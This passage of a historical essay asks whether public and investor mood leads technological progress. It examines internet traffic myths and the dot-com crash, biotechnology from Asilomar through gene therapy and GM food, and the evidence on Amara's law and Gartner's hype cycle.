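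Speech recognition and processors improved in the optimistic years as well as the gloomy ones, which weakens the contrarian claim. The claim looks attractive because the expert-systems boom ended badly and good results followed the gloom, but a mood that lagged behind progress would produce the same apparent reversal, as in the invented five-year example.

### Internet traffic and the hundred-day myth

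Experts disagreed about the internet in the mid-1990s. In Newsweek in 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for two decades, ridiculed the idea that people would buy books and read newspapers over the internet. Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, predicted in his column that the internet would collapse catastrophically in 1996. It did not, and in 1997 he blended a copy of the column with water and ate it in front of an audience.

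Enthusiasts were just as wrong to claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, later wrote a *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* that traced the hundred-day version to the telecommunications company WorldCom and its internet business, UUNet. Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth myths* that the head of London's main internet exchange repeated the claim. A former chairman of America's communications regulator wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which sold network capacity, told financial analysts that such growth proved the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand.

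Odlyzko shows in *Internet growth*, with simple arithmetic, that the claim could not be true for long. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. American backbones, the main long-distance links of the internet, carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate of growth, they would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million users worldwide, which Odlyzko chose as a generous assumption, each user would have had to receive 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most people had modems that received at most 28,000 bits a second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

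The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, doubling roughly every 110 days. After that it doubled about once a year. The table combines estimates from Odlyzko's *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* with the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies.

| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Nasdaq at the end of the year |
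|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | 752 |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,291 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 1,570 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2,193 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 4,069 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2,471 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 1,950 |

The traffic figures after 1994 are estimates because the US government stopped running the backbone and most private operators kept their figures secret. This secrecy kept outsiders from checking the mood against the facts, as it had with wartime fission research. Odlyzko admits that the evidence is often circumstantial. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, estimates slightly slower growth in the late 1990s, with traffic doubling every 12 to 18 months.

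But a better estimate was available to investors before the crash. In October 1998, seventeen months before share prices peaked, Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had published a growth rate of about 100% a year in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*.

### Share prices after March 2000

The Nasdaq closed at a record 5,048 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,114 by 9 October 2002, a loss of 78%. Internet use kept growing. Cisco, which makes network equipment, estimated that worldwide traffic rose from 84,000 terabytes a month in 2000 to 405,000 in 2002, according to Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that the share of the world's people online rose from under 1% in 1995 to about 7% in 2000, 11% in 2002 and a quarter in 2009.

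Growth in internet use did not guarantee profits. Partly because of the myth that traffic was doubling every hundred days, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre than customers needed, and the price of carrying data fell. Users benefited, but the low prices ruined many of the companies that had built the networks. WorldCom, which had also committed a huge accounting fraud, went bankrupt in July 2002.

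The extra capacity did not bring a matching surge in traffic either. Odlyzko examined the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, where capacity grew by 165% a year from 1996 to early 2001 and traffic by a steady 88%. Tripling the link's capacity in December 1998 produced only a brief spurt in traffic. On this link, at least, investment improved the service without changing how fast traffic grew.

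Share prices were a poor guide to what individual companies were worth. Pets.com sold shares to the public in February 2000 and closed that November. Amazon's shares fell from about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001, although its annual sales nearly doubled, from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. The share price passed its 1999 peak in October 2009. Investors had paid too much in 1999 and then became far too gloomy. However, Amazon is a famous survivor, and many other internet shares that were on sale in 1999 never recovered.

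Sceptics could be right about prices and still act too early. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US central bank, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices in December 1996, when the Nasdaq was at about 1,300. The index almost quadrupled before it fell below that level in 2002.

Investors' optimism about the internet was not a leading indicator of growth in its use. Traffic roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2001, including 1999, when the Nasdaq rose by 86%, and 2000, when it fell by 39%. Optimism seems to have lagged the one real burst in traffic, in 1995 and 1996, because investors went on believing in that growth rate for years after it had ended. The contrarian claim fits share prices, which were highest just before the largest losses, but not traffic growth. That growth did eventually slow, to 50–60% a year by Odlyzko's estimate in 2008. *How fast is Internet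 traffic growing?* (2008) disputes that estimate for relying only on public data. Even if the estimate is right, the slowdown came too long after the crash for investors in 2000 to have foreseen it.

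## Genetic engineering since 1973: alarm, disappointment and later results

The success of genetic engineering began to worry some biologists in 1973, when Britain was losing confidence in AI because programs worked badly. In 1974 they asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments. The mood about biotechnology has since differed greatly between medicine and food, and between Europe and the United States.

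### How recombinant DNA works

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. They usually start with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The same enzyme cuts the ring at a particular sequence and cuts out the gene the scientists want. Both cuts leave short loose strands that pair up, and a second enzyme seals the joins. Bacteria that take up the altered ring copy it whenever they divide, and under the right conditions they make the protein the new gene encodes.

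In 1973 John Morrow, a graduate student at Stanford University, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, as cells do when they use a gene. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, treats this as a turning point because it suggested that bacteria could produce human hormones.

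### The alarm of 1974 to 1977

Concern about safety began before the technique existed. In 1971 Janet Mertz, who worked in the same laboratory as Morrow, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Mertz dropped the experiment.

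Morrow's success made the question urgent. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists universally observed this moratorium.

Some of the people involved were also very hopeful. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, but a month earlier Cohen had sent Stanford's licensing office a description of their invention, and the university applied for a patent in November. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg said that the technique might completely change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics. Expectations were high, though evaluations were divided. Scientists called for the moratorium because the field was advancing so fast, not because it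 was in trouble.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted the experiments by supposed danger and demanded stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how little evidence they had, since the experiments they feared most were the ones that could have supplied it. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Lederberg and James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

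The public dispute followed in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier work and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Cambridge Day, 2026). The council voted 5 to 4 to halt the experiments that needed stronger containment for three months (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*), and later extended the halt by three months (The Harvard Crimson, *Testing 'God's Law'*).

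Seven residents, none with experience of biological research, then met twice a week for four months to examine the risks. They included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. They unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules a little stricter than the federal ones. For example, the National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge put representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the council passed the rules with no votes against, and even Vellucci voted for them.

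Bob Neer, who later helped to write Cambridge's rules for companies, thinks the scientists' caution made people more afraid, because they took the pause as an admission of guilt. Distillations recounts that in March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again.

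### What became of the fears and the rules

The NIH kept the Asilomar restrictions largely in place until the end of 1978 and then relaxed them. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools included some of them in biology courses. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had by then done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Those who had said in 1975 that there was no danger turned out to be right, but they had relied largely on intuition.

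In the late 1970s, researchers discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that a cell has to edit out before it can use the genes. Bacteria can't do this, so a stray piece of animal DNA was unlikely to do anything in *E. coli*. This eased fears but also lowered hopes, because researchers who wanted bacteria to make a human protein had more work to do. Berg and Singer recall that scientists at the time of Asilomar expected important products soon, but that these took longer than predicted.

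The rules had more effect on who first made human insulin than on whether it was made at all. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use a natural human gene, so it had to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory at Porton Down in England. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules while cloning an insulin gene. Genentech, which Boyer had founded in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson, avoided the strictest requirements because it used genes that chemists had synthesized.

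In Cambridge, regulation may even have helped the industry. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) presents research by the historian Robin Scheffler, who argues that clear local rules reassured bankers asked to lend money for laboratories and factories. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the 1976 hearing for this. They may be giving it too much credit, since companies also came for graduates and professors from Harvard and MIT, and California became another centre of the industry even though some firms there moved to avoid regulation.

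### Insulin and Genentech's shares

Insulin consists of two protein chains. Genentech's scientists and their partners at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles put the gene for each chain into separate bacteria, collected the chains and joined them chemically. They succeeded in August 1978. American regulators approved the product in October 1982, nine years after the frog experiment, and the drug company Eli Lilly sold it as Humulin.

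Genentech first sold shares to the public before the approval, on 14 October 1980, at $35 each. The price reached about $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25, although the company had nothing on the market and would not sell a drug under its own name until 1985. Investors' optimism came two years before a successful product, and Genentech became one of the most valuable companies in the industry. But it is a famous survivor, like Amazon, and many biotechnology companies that went public in the following years never produced a drug.

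The tone of the press changed just as quickly. In 1977 a headline in *Time* read "Doomsday: Tinkering with Life". By 1981, after Berg had won a Nobel Prize and Genentech had gone public, the magazine was using the headline "Shaping Life In the Lab". Headlines are weak evidence of what journalists believed, and even weaker evidence of what readers believed.

American polls from this period are hard to compare. In a survey for the Office of Technology Assessment (1987), about a quarter of Americans both objected to interfering with nature and would have preferred that nobody knew how to alter cells. *Mixed views of biotech* adds that 62% expected the benefits of science to outweigh the risks, up from 58% in 1980. In 1993, when the film *Jurassic Park* was in the news, BioWorld reported a Harris poll in which 57% said the risks of genetic engineering outweighed the benefits and 34% said the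 opposite. The Harris poll does not show that Americans had turned against biotechnology, because the 58% and 62% figures were about science in general.

### Europe's index of optimism

Europe has a much better record. From 1991 to 2010 the Eurobarometer surveys asked people whether various technologies would improve their way of life over the next twenty years, have no effect or make things worse. European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, by George Gaskell and colleagues, turns the answers into an index:

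Index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists + those who expect no effect)

It runs from −100, if everyone with an opinion is a pessimist, to +100, if everyone is an optimist. The percentages for 2010 give these scores:

| Technology | Improve | No effect | Make worse | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and information technology | 77 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 66 ÷ 95, or 69 |
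| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 53 | 7 | 20 | 20 | 33 ÷ 80, or 41 |
| Nuclear energy | 39 | 10 | 39 | 13 | 0 ÷ 88, or 0 |

Leaving out people who answered "don't know" can inflate the score of an unfamiliar technology. Nanotechnology scored 52, higher than biotechnology, although only 41% of Europeans were optimistic about it, because the score excluded the 40% who had no view.

The index for biotechnology fell until 1999, recovered by 2005 and dipped again in 2010. The index for computers stayed near 80 for most of the period and slipped a little by 2010. Nuclear energy, which entered the series in 1999, rose from about −6 in 2005 to 0 in 2010, the year Gallup recorded high support in the United States.

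The published European scores cover 12 countries in 1991 and 1993, 15 from 1996 to 2002, 25 in 2005 and 27 in 2010. Some of the countries that joined in 2004 were very optimistic about biotechnology, with scores of 81 in Malta and 79 in Estonia, so enlargement alone might have caused the recovery. The table therefore averages the same twelve countries throughout, both for the biotechnology index and for support for genetically modified (GM) food among people with an opinion. Each country counts equally, so Luxembourg has as much weight as Germany. The last column shows the area planted with GM crops worldwide, as estimated by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes such crops.

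| Year | Biotechnology index, 12 countries | Support for GM food, 12 countries | GM crops worldwide (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 54 | no figure | no figure |
| 1993 | 46 | no figure | no figure |
| 1996 | 38 | 52% | 2 |
| 1999 | 22 | 40% | 40 |
| 2002 | 35 | 42% | 59 |
| 2005 | 52 | 33% | 90 |
| 2010 | 43 | 28% | 148 |

The recovery was therefore real but uneven. Britain's score fell from 53 in 1991 to 5 in 1999 and returned to 50 by 2005, while Greece's fell from 70 to −33 and had recovered only to 35 by 2010.

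Gaskell and colleagues link the low point to a crisis of confidence in regulators after the spread of BSE ("mad cow disease") and the use of contaminated blood, neither of which biotechnology had caused. Trust in the biotechnology industry rose greatly between 1999 and 2010, which supports their explanation. They are less sure what caused the dip in 2010. The share of optimists held steady, but the share who thought biotechnology would make things worse rose from 12% to 20%. Part of the change may come from the wording, because earlier surveys asked half the sample about "biotechnology" and half about "genetic engineering", and the 2010 survey combined the two.

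The series can't be extended to the present. Eurobarometer's *What Europeans think about science and technology* explains that the 2021 survey offered six answers instead of four, separating "very" from "fairly" positive. In the European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), 67% expected biotechnology to have a positive effect, compared with 53% in 2010, but the new format may explain this apparent rise. The figure was three points lower than in 2021, even though regulators had approved the first medicine made by gene editing in the meantime. Optimism about vaccines and the fight against infectious diseases fell by nine points, to 77%, in the years after new vaccines had helped to control the Covid-19 pandemic.

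### Genetically modified food

Between 1999 and 2005, the average biotechnology index in the twelve countries rose by 30 points while support for GM food fell. Europeans judged medicine and food separately. In 2010, 64% approved of gene therapy and 63% of research on embryonic stem cells, but only 27% of those with an opinion thought GM food should be encouraged. Most people with a science degree did not support GM food either.

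In Gaskell and colleagues' analysis, worry about safety was by far the best predictor of opposition to GM food, followed by the belief that it had no benefits and a feeling that it was unnatural. They also asked about two ways to make apples resist disease, so that growers could use less pesticide. Support was 33% when the new gene came from another species, such as a bacterium, and 55% when it came from a wild apple. Opposition therefore depended on what scientists did with the technique and what people might gain from it.

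Elsewhere, farmers adopted GM crops faster than almost any earlier farming technology. By 2009 they were planting 134 million hectares, mostly in North and South America. The main crops were soybeans, maize and cotton that resisted insects or weedkillers. Six EU countries together grew about 95,000 hectares, or 0.07% of the total, and six others had formally banned the crops. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF, which had just won approval for a GM potato, gave up selling it in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States.

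European opposition to GM crops is one of the clearest cases of a negative evaluation holding back deployment, but the direction of cause and effect is partly uncertain. Support was lowest in countries that had bans and highest in most of those that grew the crops. Voters may have influenced their governments, or people may have taken a ban as evidence of danger. The opposition has also limited the growing of GM crops more than their use, since the EU still imports large amounts of GM soy for animal feed. Opposition may be weakening for some products. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules, including plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced.

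European mood would have been a useless guide to the growth of GM crops. While European support fell from 52% to 28%, the planted area worldwide grew about 85-fold.

### The promises of June 2000

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA. He said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He thought it conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases in ten years, the first treatments perhaps five years later and a complete transformation of medicine in "another 15 or 20 years".

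Ten years later the New York Times reported that the genome had yielded few new cures. Even in diagnosis, the results were disappointing. Researchers in Boston had followed the health of about 19,000 women for twelve years and tested whether 101 genetic variants previously linked to heart disease helped predict who would develop it. The variants did not improve predictions, and asking about family history worked better. Most common diseases turned out to involve many genes, each with a tiny effect.

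Meanwhile genome sequencing was improving faster than computer chips ever had. The figures below come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracks what its large sequencing centres spend per genome.

| Period | Cost per genome | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
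| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 33 months |

DNA sequencing took off when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Its cost fell about 900-fold in four years. A technology that doubled in performance every two years, as chips did, would have improved fourfold in that time.

The complaints of 2010 and the dip in Europe's index of optimism therefore came during the fastest progress in the field's history. The critics were right about the benefits up to then, but they would have been wrong to conclude that genetics was stalling. The institute's figures leave out the cost of interpreting a genome, which has fallen much less and matters more to a doctor.

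The first treatments Collins predicted arrived more or less on time. In 2003 scientists traced very high cholesterol in some families to a gene called PCSK9, and in 2015 regulators approved two drugs that block the protein it makes. Doctors also now routinely use sequencing to choose cancer drugs and diagnose rare childhood diseases. But medicine as a whole had not been completely transformed by 2020, the earliest year that his last date could mean. Clinton's forecast about cancer is almost impossible to score, because he allowed two generations for it to come true.

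### Gene therapy, from first trials to 2026

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the DNA in a patient's cells. In the usual method, scientists remove a virus's harmful genes, insert a working copy of the gene that the patient lacks, and use the virus to carry it into cells. In September 1990, NIH doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial, four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva, who lacked an enzyme that the immune system needs. She did well, but she kept taking a drug that supplied the enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new genes had helped.

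More than a hundred trials followed. In December 1995 an expert panel told the NIH that none had clearly shown a benefit, and that researchers and their sponsors had oversold the results. The panel wanted more basic research on viruses and cells. Its pessimism was justified, and the kind of research it recommended later proved decisive.

On 17 September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. Four days after doctors injected him with a virus carrying a corrective gene, a massive immune reaction killed him. Regulators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and stopped the university's gene therapy trials.

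The first convincing success came only seven months later, when doctors in Paris reported that they had given working immune systems to infants born without them. But five of the 20 children treated in Paris and London later developed leukaemia, because the virus had inserted its gene next to one that promotes cancer, and one child died. Funding and enthusiasm for gene therapy shrank after these cases.

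Researchers spent the following years finding safer viruses. James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, turned to adeno-associated viruses, and his laboratory discovered several useful ones in the early 2000s. One of them carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infants. In an early trial, all 15 treated children were alive at 20 months without permanent breathing support, compared with 8% of untreated children in an earlier study.

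China licensed a gene therapy for cancer in 2003. The European Union approved its first, Glybera, in 2012, about twenty years after the first gene therapy trial, and the United States followed in 2017. In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine to use CRISPR, a method that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors take blood-forming cells from a patient with sickle cell disease and disable a genetic switch that turns off fetal haemoglobin after birth. They return the edited cells after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow, and the patient makes healthy fetal haemoglobin again. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crises for at least a year.

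Gene therapy has done much worse as a business than as medicine. Glybera cost about a million euros, and its makers withdrew it in 2017 after a single commercial sale. Casgevy costs $2.2 million in the United States and earned only about $10 million in 2024, partly because treatment takes months and requires chemotherapy. Bluebird bio, which had three approved gene therapies and had once been worth around $10 billion, sold itself in 2025 for less than $50 million. Safety problems have also continued. In 2025 two boys with a muscle disease died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and its maker temporarily stopped shipments. In June 2026 Cambridge Day described the whole biotechnology industry as in an economic downturn.

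Gene therapy kept improving through this slump. In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug that scientists had designed for his own mutation in about six months. His disease, like Gelsinger's, lets ammonia build up in the blood. He improved enough to go home, though one patient can't show how well such drugs work in general. That November the heads of the American drug regulator proposed a quicker route to approval for such treatments. Anyone who judged gene therapy in 2026 by its companies' finances would have badly underestimated what doctors could do with it, but would have been roughly right about how few patients were receiving it.

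### Was the biotech revolution a myth?

In 2007, before most of these results, the innovation researcher Michael Hopkins and his colleagues argued that the "biotech revolution" in medicine was a myth. They thought biotechnology was changing medicine gradually, as earlier drug technologies had, and that talk of revolution had led governments to expect too much too soon. The argument is plausible because developing a new drug takes many steps, and a technique that finds promising targets ten times as fast does little for patients if the trials still take eight years.

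Their account fits the years before 2007 well, and the delays in gene therapy and in the use of the genome also followed the pattern they described. The record since 2007 is more mixed. The FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research approved 18 new drugs in 2007, two of them biological products such as antibodies, and 50 in 2024, about a third of them biological. Companies had also increased their research spending, so the rise does not prove that research had become more productive.

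Covid-19 vaccines made from messenger RNA are the best evidence against the myth argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna injected its first volunteer about nine weeks later, in March, and regulators authorised two such vaccines that December. But this followed thirty years of slow, incremental work after scientists first made mice produce a protein from injected messenger RNA in 1990. Hopkins and colleagues were therefore right that biotechnology develops slowly and incrementally, and right to tell policymakers in 2007 not to expect quick cures, but anyone who took their title to mean that large results would never come was wrong.

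### Mood before and after the results

In biotechnology, the best support for the contrarian claim comes from investors' mood. Shares in Celera, which competed with the public genome project, peaked above $200 in early 2000 and had lost more than 90% of their value by the summer of 2002. The cost of sequencing began its steepest fall five years later. An index of American biotechnology shares lost over 60% between February 2021 and May 2022, and was near the same low in October 2023, a few weeks before Britain approved Casgevy. But investors were also euphoric about Genentech in 1980, and human insulin followed within two years. High share prices have preceded both success and disappointment, and interest rates explain much of the fall after 2021.

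The claim that mood leads progress holds for the experts of 1974, who correctly expected bacteria to make medicines, though this took longer than they hoped. It fails for gene therapy, where the enthusiasm of 1990 came 22 years before the first European approval. It also fails for the European public, whose optimism in 2005 had more to do with restored trust than with new sequencing machines. More often, mood followed events. Scientists became alarmed after Morrow's experiment, and gene therapy lost support after patients were harmed, but in both cases the reaction was a poor guide to what came next. As with nuclear power and computing, the relation between mood and progress varied between groups and between parts of the technology.

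GM food differs from the other cases because public opinion directly affected deployment. Resistance kept the crops out of most European fields for decades, whereas the alarm in Cambridge led to rules that companies could accept. The social psychologist Martin Bauer holds that resistance can help developers improve a technology, a view that fits Cambridge better than GM food. The opposition was not evidence in either case that the technology was failing to advance.

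## General rules about hype and resistance, and how they fare when tested

Nuclear energy, computing and biotechnology are only three cases, but people have long drawn general rules from histories like these. According to both Amara's law and the hype cycle, early excitement about a technology tends to precede disappointment, which is consistent with the contrarian claim, at least for the first few years. Economists have studied whether investors' enthusiasm helps predict later innovation. Martin Bauer thinks public resistance can improve a technology by drawing attention to its faults.

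### Amara's law

Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, an American think tank. His law holds that people tend to overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it is unclear when Amara first said it, and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. The idea was around by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Bill Gates used two years and ten years in a 1996 book, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations.

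Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) traces the law to two mistakes. People excited about a new technology forget the mundane reasons why it has little immediate effect, and they overlook how its effects compound. Suppose the benefit of a technology starts at one unit and doubles every year, while people expect it to grow by ten units a year. Their forecast is too high at first and too low later. After three years they expect 30 units and get 8, after six they expect 60 and get 64, and after ten they expect 100 and get 1,024.

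The switch comes in the sixth year only because of the numbers chosen. Amara's wording gives no time spans, which makes it very hard to refute. If a technology still disappoints after twenty years, a defender can reply that the long run hasn't started yet. Licklider's and Gates's versions can be tested because they specify a number of years.

The law is about effects, so forecasts of deployment and benefit are the fairest test. The promises made about the human genome in 2000 fit the first half of the law well, since the first decade brought few cures. Nuclear power doesn't fit the second half. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast reactor needs 42 years ahead, and its forecast was far too high. Officials hadn't overlooked compounding, since they expected demand for electricity to keep compounding.

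The second half of Amara's law probably also looks truer than it is, because people apply it to technologies that became important and not to those that didn't, such as the airship of the 1920s. The law is a sound warning against projecting exponential growth as a straight line, but it offers no way to tell whether a disappointing technology will eventually improve.

### The hype cycle and where it came from

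The hype cycle is more specific. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced it in 1995 as a curve of expectations over time with five phases. The descriptions below mostly follow Gartner's.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A new technology attracts attention and expectations rise |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Use grows, but publicity runs ahead of the evidence |
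| Trough of disillusionment | Excitement fades as early users report poor performance and low returns |
| Slope of enlightenment | Early users see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology |
| Plateau of productivity | Many users benefit and the technology becomes mainstream |

Gerard, a system administrator and critic of cryptocurrency, traces the curve to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had observed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. He had no figures to support this, and he didn't assume that every technology would recover. He advised looking for early users who could show that the technology had worked for them. Fenn adapted the graph into a path for technologies in general. Pollock and Williams, who interviewed Fenn and other Gartner analysts for their book *After Hype*, add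 that *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's story of a Christian's journey to heaven, inspired her names for the phases.

In 1999 a Gartner analyst used the chart to predict the crash in internet companies, which Fenn regards as a validation of the chart.

But the curve is awkward to test because it combines mood with performance. Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino describe it as a bell curve of enthusiasm and disappointment followed by an S-curve of performance, in which a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The rise on the right may therefore reflect better performance rather than a recovery in mood. Speech recognition, for example, kept improving throughout the AI slump of the late 1980s.

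Gartner's analysts also decide where each technology goes on the curve. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* lists share prices, media mentions and clients' enquiries among their inputs. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that the final position is a judgement call, and that dozens of colleagues may argue over a single chart. One said they never move a technology backwards because that would mean admitting a mistake, although Gartner did move two kinds of AI service backwards in 2024. If analysts only move technologies forwards, the charts will show steady progress along the curve whether or not it happened.

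### How many technologies complete the cycle

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the research, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records, and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They suggested that researchers could still add peaks, disappointments and recoveries to existing models of how technologies develop. Their criticism therefore applies to the fixed sequence of phases, not to the fact that some technologies go through a boom and a slump.

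The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts of emerging technologies. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) gives examples from the first chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people no longer talk about it. "Emergent computing" vanished. Speech recognition looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature. Mullany concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the hype cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the successes and unconsciously recall old predictions as better than they were. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, his firm's summary, says that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". The smartphone, for example, first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment,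 without ever having been at the peak.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work and gives the most useful counts. Its journalists tracked technologies through Gartner's charts over time and added their own calculations. They estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten do not rise again.

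If the fifth of technologies that completed the cycle are the same as the four in ten that recovered from the trough, then about half of all the technologies fell into it (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5), and roughly 30% of the total never recovered. The other half never had such a fall. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general slump. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes boomed and then slumped, and by 2024 neither had meaningfully recovered. Britain's railways completed the cycle because companies used money raised in the share mania to finish the network after the crash.

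The counts are rough and may understate how often technologies recover. Raskino says that a hype cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, so some technologies from the first chart would have finished only in 2025. Gartner now removes technologies from the chart after three years at most, so researchers have to use other sources to find out what became of them. The results also depend on when the count is made. According to The Economist, research interest in AI was still declining in 2020, so a count that year could have listed AI as a technology that had slumped twice and never reached the plateau.

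The technologies in the earlier chapters are just as varied. Gene therapy went through all five phases in about thirty years. Computer chips never had a trough in performance, and American reactor orders have not recovered in the five decades since their peak. Enthusiasts for a disappointing technology often cite the hype cycle as evidence that it will recover, and Gerard says this is common among promoters of Bitcoin. By The Economist's estimate, the chance of recovery is about 40%.

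### Falling share prices and better prospects

Shares in new technologies often soar and then crash, even though investors have more reason than most people to be careful, since they lose money when they are wrong. Pástor and Veronesi (2009) proposed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* that this can happen even if investors are entirely rational. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) counts their paper among the most successful attempts to explain the internet boom without concluding that "investors went crazy".

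In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, so companies try it on a small scale. If it fails, the rest of the economy is hardly affected, and investors can offset the risk by owning other shares. Good results raise expected profits and push share prices up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Any later bad news about it would then hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can't offset that risk, so they demand a higher return, which means paying less for the same expected profit.

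If a share will pay an expected $100 in ten years and investors want a return of 5% a year, they will pay about $61 for it. If good news raises the expected payment by a fifth, to $120, but investors now want 10% a year, they will pay only about $46, roughly a quarter less than before.

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq, an index of mostly technology shares, became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market and three times as volatile. Productivity growth accelerated after 2002. Railway shares fell further than others up to 1857, about when large-scale adoption seems to have become certain. These findings fit the model, but two revolutions are a very small sample. In the model, investors can't see the fall coming, and historians notice the pattern because they pick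 out the technologies that succeeded.

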